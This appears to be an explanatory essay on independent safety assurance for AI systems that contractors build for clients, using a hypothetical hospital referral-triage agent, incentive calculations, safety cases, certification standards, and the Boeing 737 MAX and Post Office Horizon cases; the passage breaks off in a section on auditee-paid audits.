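# Third-party safety assurance for AI systems that contractors build for clients

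## Who builds, who buys and who vouches for a commissioned AI system?

In third-party safety assurance, an independent body gathers and judges evidence on whether a system is as safe as its builder claims. Consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all undergo scrutiny of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems face less rigorous scrutiny, although a market for AI assurance has developed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, with about £1 billion of value added in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of that market, and the roadmap describes the quality of the assurance sold as currently unclear.

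Many organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and city councils, hire a contractor to build the system. The contractor connects a language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to read and write it) to the organisation's data and software, then hands over the result with a statement that it is safe. The buyer's own staff can rarely check that statement. How far they can rely on it depends on who else has examined the system, which parts they examined, and whether they had a stake in the result.

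### A hospital and its referral agent

Suppose a hospital commissions an AI agent, a system that can act through other software as well as produce text, to read letters in which general practitioners refer patients to specialists and flag the urgent ones. The hospital is the client, the organisation that commissions and uses the system. The contractor is the firm that designs, builds or integrates it. The model provider is the company that trains and controls the underlying language model, and it may or may not be the contractor. An assessor is whoever examines the system and reports on it. Patients are the first people harmed by a wrong answer, but they sign no contract about the agent and may never learn that it read their letters.

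In most rheumatology services, a consultant or senior registrar triages referrals by reading free-text letters, according to *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, which compares 23 language models at the job. The conditions range from giant cell arteritis, an emergency that threatens the patient's sight, to worn joints that can safely wait months. Under-triage leaves an urgent patient in the slow queue, while over-triage fills urgent slots with people who could have waited. Human readers are slow and their judgement varies, as *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* notes, so the consultants' decisions are an imperfect standard for judging the agent's.

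The contractor turns a general language model into a referral agent by adding prompts, tools, access to patient data and a step where a nurse reviews the agent's proposals. No single party controls all of these parts.

| Part | Who controls it | How it can harm a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Model provider | Misreads an unusual description of vision loss; gives different answers after an update |
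| Prompts (standing instructions to the model) | Contractor | Omit a dangerous condition or set the bar for "urgent" too high |
| Tools (software that the agent can call, for example to fetch test results or file a letter) | Contractor, within what the hospital's systems allow | Put a letter in the wrong queue; return a blank where a result should be |
| Access to patient data | Hospital grants it, contractor configures it | Too little hides a relevant diagnosis; too much exposes private records |
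| Human review | Hospital supplies the staff, contractor usually designs the screen | A nurse who sees only flagged letters cannot catch a missed one |
| Setting (which clinics, which letters) | Hospital | Staff extend the agent to a clinic for which nobody tested it |

Some failures don't belong to a single row of the table. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. The referral agent could fail in the same way. If the laboratory system times out, a tool might return an empty field, which the model treats as unremarkable, following an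 instruction in its prompt about absent results. The letter then joins the routine queue and the nurse never sees it, yet each supplier can show that its own part worked as intended.

Neumann and Singh argue that the difficulty arises because each party typically sees and controls only the part it manages, so nobody observes the whole chain. This limits assessors as much as builders. An assessor who tests only the model will miss the empty field, while one who tests only the finished agent may find the missed letter but be unable to tell the hospital who should repair what.

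### What the words mean

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard vocabulary from ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. Confidence in a claim is not enough without those grounds, since a good sales presentation can also make a client confident.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is the usual reference for the activities that supply the grounds for assurance. An audit gathers relevant information about something and evaluates it objectively against requirements set beforehand. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. If the contractor reports that the agent agreed with the consultants on 95 per cent of last year's letters, an assessor can verify the figure from the records.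 If the contractor claims that the agent will do as well next winter, with new doctors writing the letters, the assessor can confirm only that the claim is plausible.

Attestation means issuing a statement that the requirements are met. It is called declaration when the builder issues the statement and certification when an independent body does. Accreditation is an authority's attestation that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

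Writers on AI use these terms in different ways, especially "audit" and "assurance". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from accounting. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after release, to find compliance failures, while assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers call this second activity an audit too. Brundage and colleagues, for example, use "audit" for work that covers a company's governance and decision-making and continues as its systems change. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses "assurance" as the broader term and lists bias audits and compliance audits among its techniques.

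Using "assurance" as the umbrella term causes the least confusion. Assurance then means gathering and judging evidence to give someone justified confidence in a stated claim. An audit is one form of assurance, in which an auditor examines something against stated criteria and reports a finding. The criteria matter more than the label. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", so a hospital has bought advice if its "assurance report" contains no criteria.

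### First, second and third parties

Assurance by the builder is first-party, assurance by the client is second-party, and assurance by a body independent of both is third-party. ISO/IEC classifies assurance by the assessor's interest and by who controls the assessor. A consultant whom the contractor hires and directs to run an internal audit is still doing first-party work, even if the consultant works for a separate firm. An expert who tests the agent on the hospital's behalf is doing second-party work. Consumer groups and regulators that protect the public also count as second parties because they represent users' interests. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in what it assesses.

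This definition does not depend on who pays the assessor. A testing firm that the contractor pays but does not control can still count as a third party, as in much commercial certification. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, instead class every auditor under contract to the developer as second-party and keep "third-party" for researchers, journalists, regulators and others with no contractual tie. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls hired outside auditors "external" and likewise reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by contrast, a third-party audit is one that an ostensibly independent party is engaged to carry out, and the work of journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit. Kim and colleagues ask only that the assessors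 be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would admit a colleague from another department.

The same firm, paid by a contractor to test a referral agent, is a third party in one text and a second party in another. A hospital that reads "independently assessed by a third party" in a tender therefore learns little unless it also knows who chose the assessor, who paid, and who could block the report's release.

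### "Safe" as a claim with limits

Nobody can certify simply that the referral agent is safe. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits, with stated uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "The agent is safe" includes none of these details. A testable claim might be that, in the hospital's adult rheumatology clinic, with version 3 of the agent and a nurse reviewing its proposals, fewer than 1 in 200 urgent referrals end up in the routine queue, with 95 per cent confidence. The claim would apply for six months, or until the contractor or the model provider changes anything, if that happens sooner.

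Each element of the claim prevents a misreading of the result. The version matters because AI systems change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically once those conditions fail. The use matters because triage performance often does not carry over from one setting to another. *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* planned from the outset to interpret each study's result in light of its own clinical pathway, reference standard and level of urgency, and not to treat it as transferable. The harm matters because an agent may almost never miss an urgent letter simply by flagging nearly everything. The claim above does not cover over-triage, leaks of patient records or whether the agent does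 worse with letters about patients who speak little English.

The failure rate is how often the agent fails. Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports that rate, and it depends on the number of cases. Suppose the assessor checks a random sample of urgent letters and finds no misses. If the true miss rate were 1 in 200, the chance of finding none in n letters would be (1 − 1/200)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent only when n reaches about 600. If one letter in ten is urgent, the assessor must draw some 6,000 letters at random to find that many, and specialists must settle the correct answer for each. Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, tested five models on 100 hypothetical eye-clinic referrals against expert triage. Even if all 100 had been urgent and a model had caught every one, the result would still have been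 compatible with a miss rate of nearly 3 per cent. A study of that size can help a hospital judge whether the idea is worth pursuing, but it is too small to support the 1-in-200 claim.

ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish confidence that a system meets its specification from confidence that the specification meets real needs. The agent might apply the hospital's written urgency criteria perfectly while those criteria omit a dangerous condition. An assessor asked only whether the agent meets its specification would pass it. A safety case is the structured argument that links such claims to their evidence.

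### Three certificates that buyers confuse

A contractor bidding for the hospital's work may well display a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work, including how it handles risk and data quality. The certificate attests that these exist and conform to the standard, which is far from a test of a product. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger firm, and a new firm can seek a certificate before its business is fully operational if it can show suitable procedures and governance. ISO publishes the standard but does not certify anyone, so applicants must go to an outside certification body, according to its *Conformity assessment*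 page.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the standard numbered 42006, sets the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Training slides from IAS (2021), an accreditation body, give a similar rule for management-system certificates in general, under which a statement on packaging may not imply in any way that the product itself is certified. Under 42006, a certifier may not sell its certification clients advice on AI management or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It must also have insurance or an equivalent for damage arising from breaches of organisational obligations, which the standard expressly distinguishes from product liability.

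The certificate still has some value, because a contractor with a working process for recording incidents and reviewing changes is more likely to notice that its agent has begun to miss letters. But the hospital would be wrong to infer a miss rate from it, because the certifier's task did not include measuring one. According to *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Compact article for auditors, ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 do not cover the assurance of individual AI systems and cannot alone provide the assurance that the EU's AI Act requires.

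A certificate for the model would instead cover what the underlying language model can and cannot do before anyone builds on it. No established certificate of this kind exists. The closest is a scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out material deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. The audits cover the company as a whole, because testing one component in isolation can mislead about the risk of the rest. Such an audit would matter to the hospital because, in their view, an audit of a firm that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model, or the system it belongs to, has also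 been audited. It would still provide no information about the prompts, the laboratory link or the nurse. Brundage and colleagues exclude firms that merely integrate a model from their scheme and call for separate assessment in each high-risk setting.

The hospital needs the last kind, a certificate for the finished system in use. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, covers product certification, and ISO/IEC allow a certifier working under it to reuse a management-system certificate to avoid double testing. Reuse saves work only where the two certifications overlap, so somebody must still test the agent. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment of any system it classes as high-risk, in some cases by an outside body, but Compact reported that auditors were still waiting for the harmonised standard that would define how to conduct one. The UK government left AI product certification out of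 its 2025 plans. In practice, the certificate a contractor can most easily obtain is therefore the least relevant to what the hospital needs.

### Renting the model or owning it

The hospital's position also depends on whether the contractor and the model provider are the same company. A contractor that rents the model sends text to the provider's servers and gets answers back, and Neumann and Singh observe that such services often give no insight into the model's internal workings. The contractor can vouch for its own prompts and tools, but it can report only what it has measured from outside about the model and what the provider has told it. An update by the provider can also change the agent's behaviour when the contractor's code stays the same.

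A contractor that owns the model can examine how it was trained. The deployment companies that AI labs set up in 2026 come close to this arrangement, so one corporate group can trace a missed letter from the nurse's screen back to the model's training if it chooses to. But the hospital loses a party that might have disagreed with the model's developer. A contractor that rents a model has a commercial reason to complain when the model fails, while one that sells its own has a reason to blame something else.

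The boundary between developer and contractor is not always clear. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so a contractor can run its own copy without having trained it or knowing much about how it was made. Nobody else will update that copy. Brundage and colleagues count as a developer any company that significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities, for instance through further training or by giving it tools. A contractor that only writes prompts for the referral agent clearly falls outside that definition, but one that retrains a frontier model on ten years of the hospital's letters may fall within it.

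## Why is a contractor's own word weak evidence, and when is it strong?

When the contractor tells the hospital that its referral agent is safe, it knows far more about the agent than the hospital does, and it earns more if the hospital believes the statement. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal hires someone to act on its behalf and the agent is whoever it hires, so in economists' terms the hospital is the principal and the contractor is the agent. (The word has no connection with AI agents.)

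### What the hospital cannot see

Hidden information is something the contractor knows and the hospital does not. For example, an engineer might notice in the last week of testing that the referral agent treats an empty laboratory result as a normal one. Hidden action is something the contractor does, or neglects to do, without the hospital seeing. The contractor might test the agent on 200 letters after promising 2,000, or stop testing as soon as the results look good. A duty to disclose helps with hidden information, because somebody has a record of the defect, but it does little about hidden action, because a contractor that skipped a test has no result to disclose.

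George Akerlof showed in 1970 that a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, studied sellers who also tell buyers what they need. A mechanic diagnoses a fault and charges to repair it, but the driver knows only that the car runs again, not whether it needed the new part. Darby and Karni introduced the term credence goods for services like this, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* compares them with the goods in Phillip Nelson's earlier classification. Buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes before paying, and learn what a wine is like by drinking it.

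The hospital will soon notice if the referral agent flags too many letters, because the urgent clinics fill up within weeks and the consultants complain. It may notice a missed letter late or never. The letter joins the routine queue, where nobody may read it for months, and if the patient loses the sight of one eye in that time, the family may blame the disease and never learn that a letter had reached the hospital. A contractor that wants a satisfied client therefore has a reason to tune the agent towards fewer flags, even if the agent then misses more letters.

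In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that after paying, a customer may still worry that the expert charged for work that nobody did or that the customer did not need. A hospital could likewise pay for tests that nobody ran or for an extra safety module it does not need. The experiment in *The Economics of Credence Goods* tested whether liability, verifiability, reputation and competition discourage such cheating. For the hospital, liability is what the contractor must pay when the agent fails, and verifiability is the hospital's ability to check the work. A short calculation shows how closely the two depend on each other.

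### When concealment pays

Suppose the contractor has found the empty-result defect and the hospital has not. Repairing it costs the contractor c. If the contractor keeps quiet, there is a chance q that the defect surfaces and someone traces it to the contractor, which then loses L. The expected cost of keeping quiet is q times L. A contractor that considers only its own money will therefore repair the defect only if

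q × L ≥ c.

In a hypothetical case, the repair costs $400,000 because the contractor must rewrite the laboratory link and repeat its tests. The contract caps the contractor's loss at $2 million if the problem is discovered. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, concealment has an expected cost of $200,000, so it is cheaper than the repair. If an outside assessor raises the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, the expected cost of concealment rises to $1 million and the repair becomes cheaper. The two choices cost the same when the chance of discovery (q) equals the repair cost (c) divided by the loss (L), which is 20 per cent here.

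| Invented situation (repair costs $400,000) | q | L | q × L | Cheaper for the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assessor | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Conceal |
| Assessor | 50% | $2 million | $1 million | Repair |
| No assessor, higher cap | 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | Repair |
| Assessor, lower cap | 50% | $500,000 | $250,000 | Conceal |

A hospital can thus encourage honesty through better checking or a higher cap, but a low enough cap can cancel the effect of a good assessor. With a cap below $400,000, the repair would not be worthwhile for the contractor even if discovery were certain.

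The figures for the assessor assume that a defect the assessor finds costs the contractor as much as one that surfaces through an injury. Often it will cost much less, because the contractor can repair it for $400,000 before anyone gets hurt and continue the project. Suppose the assessor has a 50 per cent chance of finding the defect, and the contractor still faces a 10 per cent chance of a $2 million loss if the assessor misses it. The expected cost of keeping quiet is then half of $400,000 plus half of $200,000, or $300,000, which is less than the cost of repairing at once. Keeping quiet remains cheaper at any chance of detection below 100 per cent. The assessor still protects patients by catching half of these defects, but does nothing to make the contractor more candid. To do that in this example, being caught must cost the contractor at least $200,000 on top of the repair, through a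 contractual penalty or lost business.

The example so far assumes that the contractor knows about the defect, but it might prefer not to look. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the defect exists, and a test would show for certain whether it does. At the original 10 per cent chance of discovery, the contractor would not repair the defect even if the test found it, so the test is worth nothing to it. At 50 per cent with the full $2 million loss, finding and repairing the defect saves the contractor $600,000 whenever the defect exists, so it should be willing to pay up to $120,000 for the test. The pressure that makes a contractor deal with known defects also gives it a reason to search for unknown ones.

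The value of a contractor's safety declaration as evidence depends on whether concealing a defect is more profitable than repairing it. Imagine 100 contractors, 20 of which know of a serious defect in their systems. If concealment is more profitable, all 20 declare their systems safe, and a hospital that hears such a declaration still faces a 20 per cent chance of a known defect, the same as before it heard the declaration. If repair is more profitable and 18 of the 20 fix the defect first, the same declaration leaves only a 2 per cent chance. An admission of a defect is good evidence in either situation, because a contractor rarely gains by inventing faults in its own product. The exception is a contractor that charges extra for the repair, which puts the hospital in the same position as Darby and Karni's driver.

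### What the calculation leaves out

The contractor's calculation does not include the harm to patients. If the empty-result defect blinded five people instead of one, the harm would be five times as great, but the cap would still limit the contractor's loss to $2 million, so its choice would not change.

The calculation also assumes that the client wants to know about any problems. A hospital board that has promised the public shorter waiting times may prefer a clean certificate to a thorough assessment. A critical assessment could delay the launch, oblige the hospital to recall patients, and give a patient's lawyer a document to quote. The hospital therefore has its own reason to keep q low, and it can do so by choosing a narrow assessment or none at all.

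A contractor is made up of people with different incentives, so it may not weigh the three numbers as one person would. The engineer who finds the defect may have no say over the repair budget, the manager who controls the budget has a deadline, and any eventual loss may fall on their successors. Nobody knows q, and a manager under pressure will tend to underestimate it. Other motives encourage honesty. Engineers take pride in their work, some would refuse to sign a false statement, and a firm that hopes to sell to forty more hospitals has more to lose than one contract. The condition is a poor guide to what a given engineer will do, but it shows whether the terms of a contract encourage honesty.

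### The case for relying on the builder

In established safety engineering, developers do much of the safety analysis themselves, and independent reviewers scrutinise it. This has little to do with trust: McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that analysing the safety of a system in its setting requires seeing the design.

The standard methods of safety analysis require knowing how a system's parts connect, and the contractor is best placed to know this. Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard, such as an urgent letter in the routine queue, and traces every combination of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a single failure, such as a laboratory system that times out, and traces its consequences. An outsider who sees only the finished referral agent could test it on thousands of letters while the laboratory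 system was working and never find the defect. The contractor's engineers could find it in an afternoon by reading the instruction about absent results. If the hospital discounted everything that came from the contractor, it would lose the best-informed analysis available, and an outside assessor would have little to assess.

McDermid and colleagues judge that this division of labour has worked well in aerospace and healthcare, including through large changes in technology such as composite materials in aircraft and decision-support software in hospitals. They concede that adapting it to AI quickly enough is proving hard. Scrutiny has historically focused more on the decision to put a system into service than on later updates, which suits an aircraft wing better than an AI agent whose underlying model may change several times a year.

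The practice also depends on independent scrutiny, and McDermid and colleagues note that the independence required generally rises with the potential for harm. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, ties the requirement to four safety integrity levels. At the lowest, the assessor can be an independent person, even a colleague from the same department. At the highest, the assessor must come from an independent organisation. In between, an unfamiliar, complex or novel design calls for greater independence. The referral agent would be highly novel, and a missed letter can lead to a patient losing their sight, so by this logic the hospital should want an assessor from a separate organisation. An agent that only suggested appointment times might need no more than a competent colleague who had not worked on it.

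Software engineers also practise independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks a project while its developers are still building it. IEEE 1012, the standard for this work, describes three kinds of independence. Technically independent checkers took no part in the development and form their own view of the problem. Managerially independent checkers decide for themselves what to examine and can report without the developer's permission. Financially independent checkers have a budget that the developer does not control. An expert whom the contractor hires can easily be only technically independent.

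### How a safety case works

Builders often contribute a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. In many sectors, engineers start the case early, revise it throughout the system's life and submit it for a final independent check before the regulator approves the system.

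*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Assurance 2.0, a form of assurance case that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2021. The case's author breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, then explains why the evidence supports the small claims and why these together establish the large one. The author must then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might fail to support it. If the author can't answer a defeater, they narrow the claim or record the doubt as a remaining risk, so that whoever approves the system can see what they are accepting.

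For the referral agent, the top claim could be the 1-in-200 limit on missed urgent referrals, with its stated conditions. The case supporting that claim might look roughly like this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The written criteria cover every condition that needs an urgent appointment | Rheumatologists from other hospitals review them and compare them with past emergencies | The reviewers trained on the same guideline and share its omissions |
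| The agent applies the criteria correctly | No misses among 600 urgent letters drawn at random from the clinic's post | The contractor had already used some of those letters to write the prompts |
| A missing test result never makes a letter look less urgent | Engineers cut the laboratory link on purpose, and every affected letter goes to the nurse | They tested a broken link but not a result filed under the wrong patient |
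| The nurse catches some of the agent's mistakes | The nurse checks a random sample of unflagged letters, and finds most of the urgent letters that the assessor has planted there | Staff drop the sample in a busy winter |
| The system in use is the system that the contractor tested | A record of every change to prompts, tools and model | The model provider changes the model without notice |

The case needs an argument for why these claims are sufficient together. The 600 letters measure everyday performance, but if the contractor replays old letters while the laboratory system is working, even a perfect score isn't evidence of performance during outages. The claim about missing results has to cover outages. Neither claim helps if the criteria leave out a dangerous condition, so the case begins with the criteria.

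An outside assessor can use the doubts to decide what to check. To address the worry about reused letters, the assessor could draw a fresh sample and keep it from the contractor. A safety case also changes the contractor's incentives, because false claims are more likely to be discovered when they are specific. For example, it is easy to expose a false claim that engineers cut the laboratory link and every letter reached the nurse.

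The weakness is that the contractor writes both the claims and the list of doubts about them. A contractor that wants to hide the empty-result defect will leave out the row about missing results, and the rest of the table will look the same. Reviewers who only check the answers to the listed doubts would approve the table. Reviewers need to know the system well enough to notice missing doubts, and they need some way to learn what the contractor's own engineers worry about.

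In the past, a good safety case showed that its authors understood the system, but Barrett and colleagues warn that schedule pressure and AI-generated documents can now produce a coherent case that nobody understands. They propose that the decision-maker write a statement of what they do and do not understand. Others can then test that understanding by asking the decision-maker to explain the system, reason about it, predict its behaviour, challenge the case and revise their view. At the hospital, the medical director should be able to predict where a letter goes when the laboratory link fails. Barrett and colleagues tried the wider method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code, and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that searching for weaknesses led them to change the system and the decision as well as the document.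 However, the method's own developers ran these exercises, and they did not try out the tests of the decision-maker's understanding.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one operated by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model in March 2017. Good Morning America reported that Congress requires the FAA to delegate some certification work to manufacturers under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives did this work on the FAA's behalf. This arrangement is close to the one McDermid and colleagues describe, in which a knowledgeable builder does the analysis and an independent body scrutinises it.

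The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest congressional account. Over 18 months, the committee's staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not bipartisan. They blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

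Much of the report concerns MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. In a company test, one of Boeing's own pilots took about ten seconds to respond to it and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld the result from the FAA, according to a summary of the findings by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The committee found that Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, and took this as a strong argument for creating one. Business Jet Traveler magazine reported that an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that Boeing did not make adequate design changes.

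Boeing's people knew their aircraft best, as defenders of builders' assurance would expect, and the test pilot identified the danger before the FAA did. But the knowledge stayed inside the company, partly because the employees whose job was to represent the regulator also worked for the firm that would have paid for a redesign. Even within Boeing, not everyone who needed the knowledge had it. The committee found that the aircraft's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, which is the failing that Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to guard against.

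The regulator's scrutiny also failed. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Scrutiny of changes to the existing design was weak too. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and it received an amendment to the existing certificate. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the crashes partly to a control software update that went into service without adequate review, and partly to pilots' lack of training in countering the errors that followed. For the hospital, the equivalent would be a version 4 of the referral agent that the contractor calls a minor update and nobody retests with the nurses.

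Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee objected that an unsafe aircraft could comply. Its chair, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe, and people died".

The MAX case fits the repair condition badly. Boeing stood to lose an enormous amount if the aircraft crashed, and has since faced lawsuits and investigations around the world, so a high L did not prevent the failure. One possible explanation, based on the report's account of production pressure, is that people with deadlines underestimated the chance of disaster. The MAX is also only one case, and Davis and colleagues stress that such accidents are rare in aerospace, which requires independent auditors, a traceable process and tests of the whole system. It is therefore better evidence of what happens when those conditions weaken than of how delegated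 assurance works in general.

### Fujitsu, the Post Office and Horizon

The Horizon case is closer to the hospital's situation, because the Post Office commissioned a computer system from another organisation and relied on that organisation's word. The Post Office introduced Horizon in 2000 to run the accounts of its British branches. ICL, later part of Fujitsu, designed and operated it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, were responsible for any shortfall in their accounts. When they blamed the computer, the Post Office disbelieved them, and around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025).

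After subpostmasters sued, the High Court judge Peter Fraser examined the system itself. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that the original Horizon was not robust and that its bugs could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu had powers over branch accounts that it "sought to keep from the court" until shortly before the trial and may not have fully disclosed even to the Post Office. As a result, the Post Office had made misleading public statements. According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, Fujitsu staff could alter and delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and probably used such powers about once a day over the system's life.

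This was hidden information on a large scale, and Fujitsu also controlled most of the means of uncovering it. It kept no logs of this access before 2009, and until 2015 the logs recorded only when staff signed on and off. Subpostmasters could see their own transaction records for 42 days at first and later for 60. Only the audit data showed which keys someone had pressed in a branch. The Post Office had to get that data through Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds per request above a yearly allowance. Fraser cited Post Office documents suggesting that the charge may have discouraged some requests, though he did not accept cost as an excuse for failing to consult the best evidence. In the repair condition's terms, the contractor partly set its own chance of discovery. The referral agent's contractor could do the same if only it had the record of which letters the agent had read and how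 it had ranked them.

The client's own conduct was as damaging. In *Horizon — Response to Challenges Regarding Systems Integrity* (2010), Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, assured its managing director that the system was sound, partly because it had no "backdoors". He also recorded why the Post Office had decided against an independent review. Some of his reasons were respectable. A review would be valid only as of the date it was completed, and Ernst & Young and Deloitte would both have attached significant caveats. But he also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. If it appeared to doubt its own system, he wrote, the courts would have to halt all its criminal prosecutions, and the Court of Appeal might ask about people already in prison.

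A client in that position wants reassurance more than information, and Ismay's paper offered plenty of it. It mentioned praise for the new system's architecture from the consultancy Gartner, a satisfactory security audit, and a forthcoming certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard. None of these measured how often Horizon produced a false shortfall, and Ismay acknowledged that Ernst & Young's annual audit would not give a specific opinion on the systems. The courts had also offered reassurance. In a case against the subpostmaster Lee Castleton, a judge concluded that Horizon was working properly after the Post Office relied on transaction logs that Horizon had produced. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* recounts how counsel at the public inquiry into the scandal challenged Ismay's description of his paper as an objective review.

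The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his findings in July 2025. It deals mainly with the victims' suffering and compensation. He concluded that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon was capable of error, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result. The other five volumes will cover the system's history and who was to blame. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that he was still some months from finishing them. They had not appeared by the end of November, when police said they were focusing on 15 suspects (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). The inquiry has therefore not yet published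 its conclusions on what Fujitsu's managers knew and whom they told.

The contractor's loss has so far been small compared with the harm. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Taxpayers funded these payments. Fujitsu's European head told a parliamentary committee in January 2024 that the company was "morally obligated" to contribute, but more than two years later it had paid nothing towards redress, Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses* reported. Fujitsu said it was discussing its contribution with the government. A contractor that had foreseen all this in 2000 would have had little financial reason to disclose the defects in its system.

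Yet some of the best evidence against Horizon came from Fujitsu. Its engineers kept internal records of errors and their causes, and in February 2006 one of them wrote that "this bug has been around for years". The subpostmasters' expert used these records to show that Horizon had numerous bugs, and Fraser largely accepted his conclusions. The Post Office had first denied that one set of the records existed, then called it irrelevant, and finally argued that it belonged to Fujitsu and was outside the Post Office's control. Staff were not always candid in the records, and sometimes closed an entry with a code that blamed the user after establishing that the user was not at fault. But they wrote the records for each other to help fix the system, so they had less reason to make it look good.

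The hospital could ask for the same kind of record, with a contract that gives it, or an assessor acting for it, continuous access to the contractor's defect log. The hospital would learn more from the log than from a signed declaration, and would have learned of the empty-result defect on the day the engineer wrote it down. The contractor's staff might write less freely once they knew the client was reading, but they would still need to describe faults to one another to repair them. An assessor could also compare the log with code changes to find unreported repairs.

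## Does an outside auditor help if the audited party pays?

A hospital that has obtained access to the contractor's defect log still needs someone competent to read it. The contractor may offer to hire a testing firm and forward its report. This is an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the audited party chooses and pays its auditor. Companies buy audits of their accounts this way, as manufacturers do with much of their product certification.

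The testing firm then faces its own version of the contractor's calculation. Suppose it makes a profit of $100,000 a year from the contractor and expects four more years of work if this year's report is clean. A report that exposes the empty-result defect would cost it $400,000. If it leaves the defect out, there is a chance r that the omission comes to light, in which case the firm loses M in damages and lost custom. A firm that considers only its own money will report the defect only if

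r × M ≥ $400,000.

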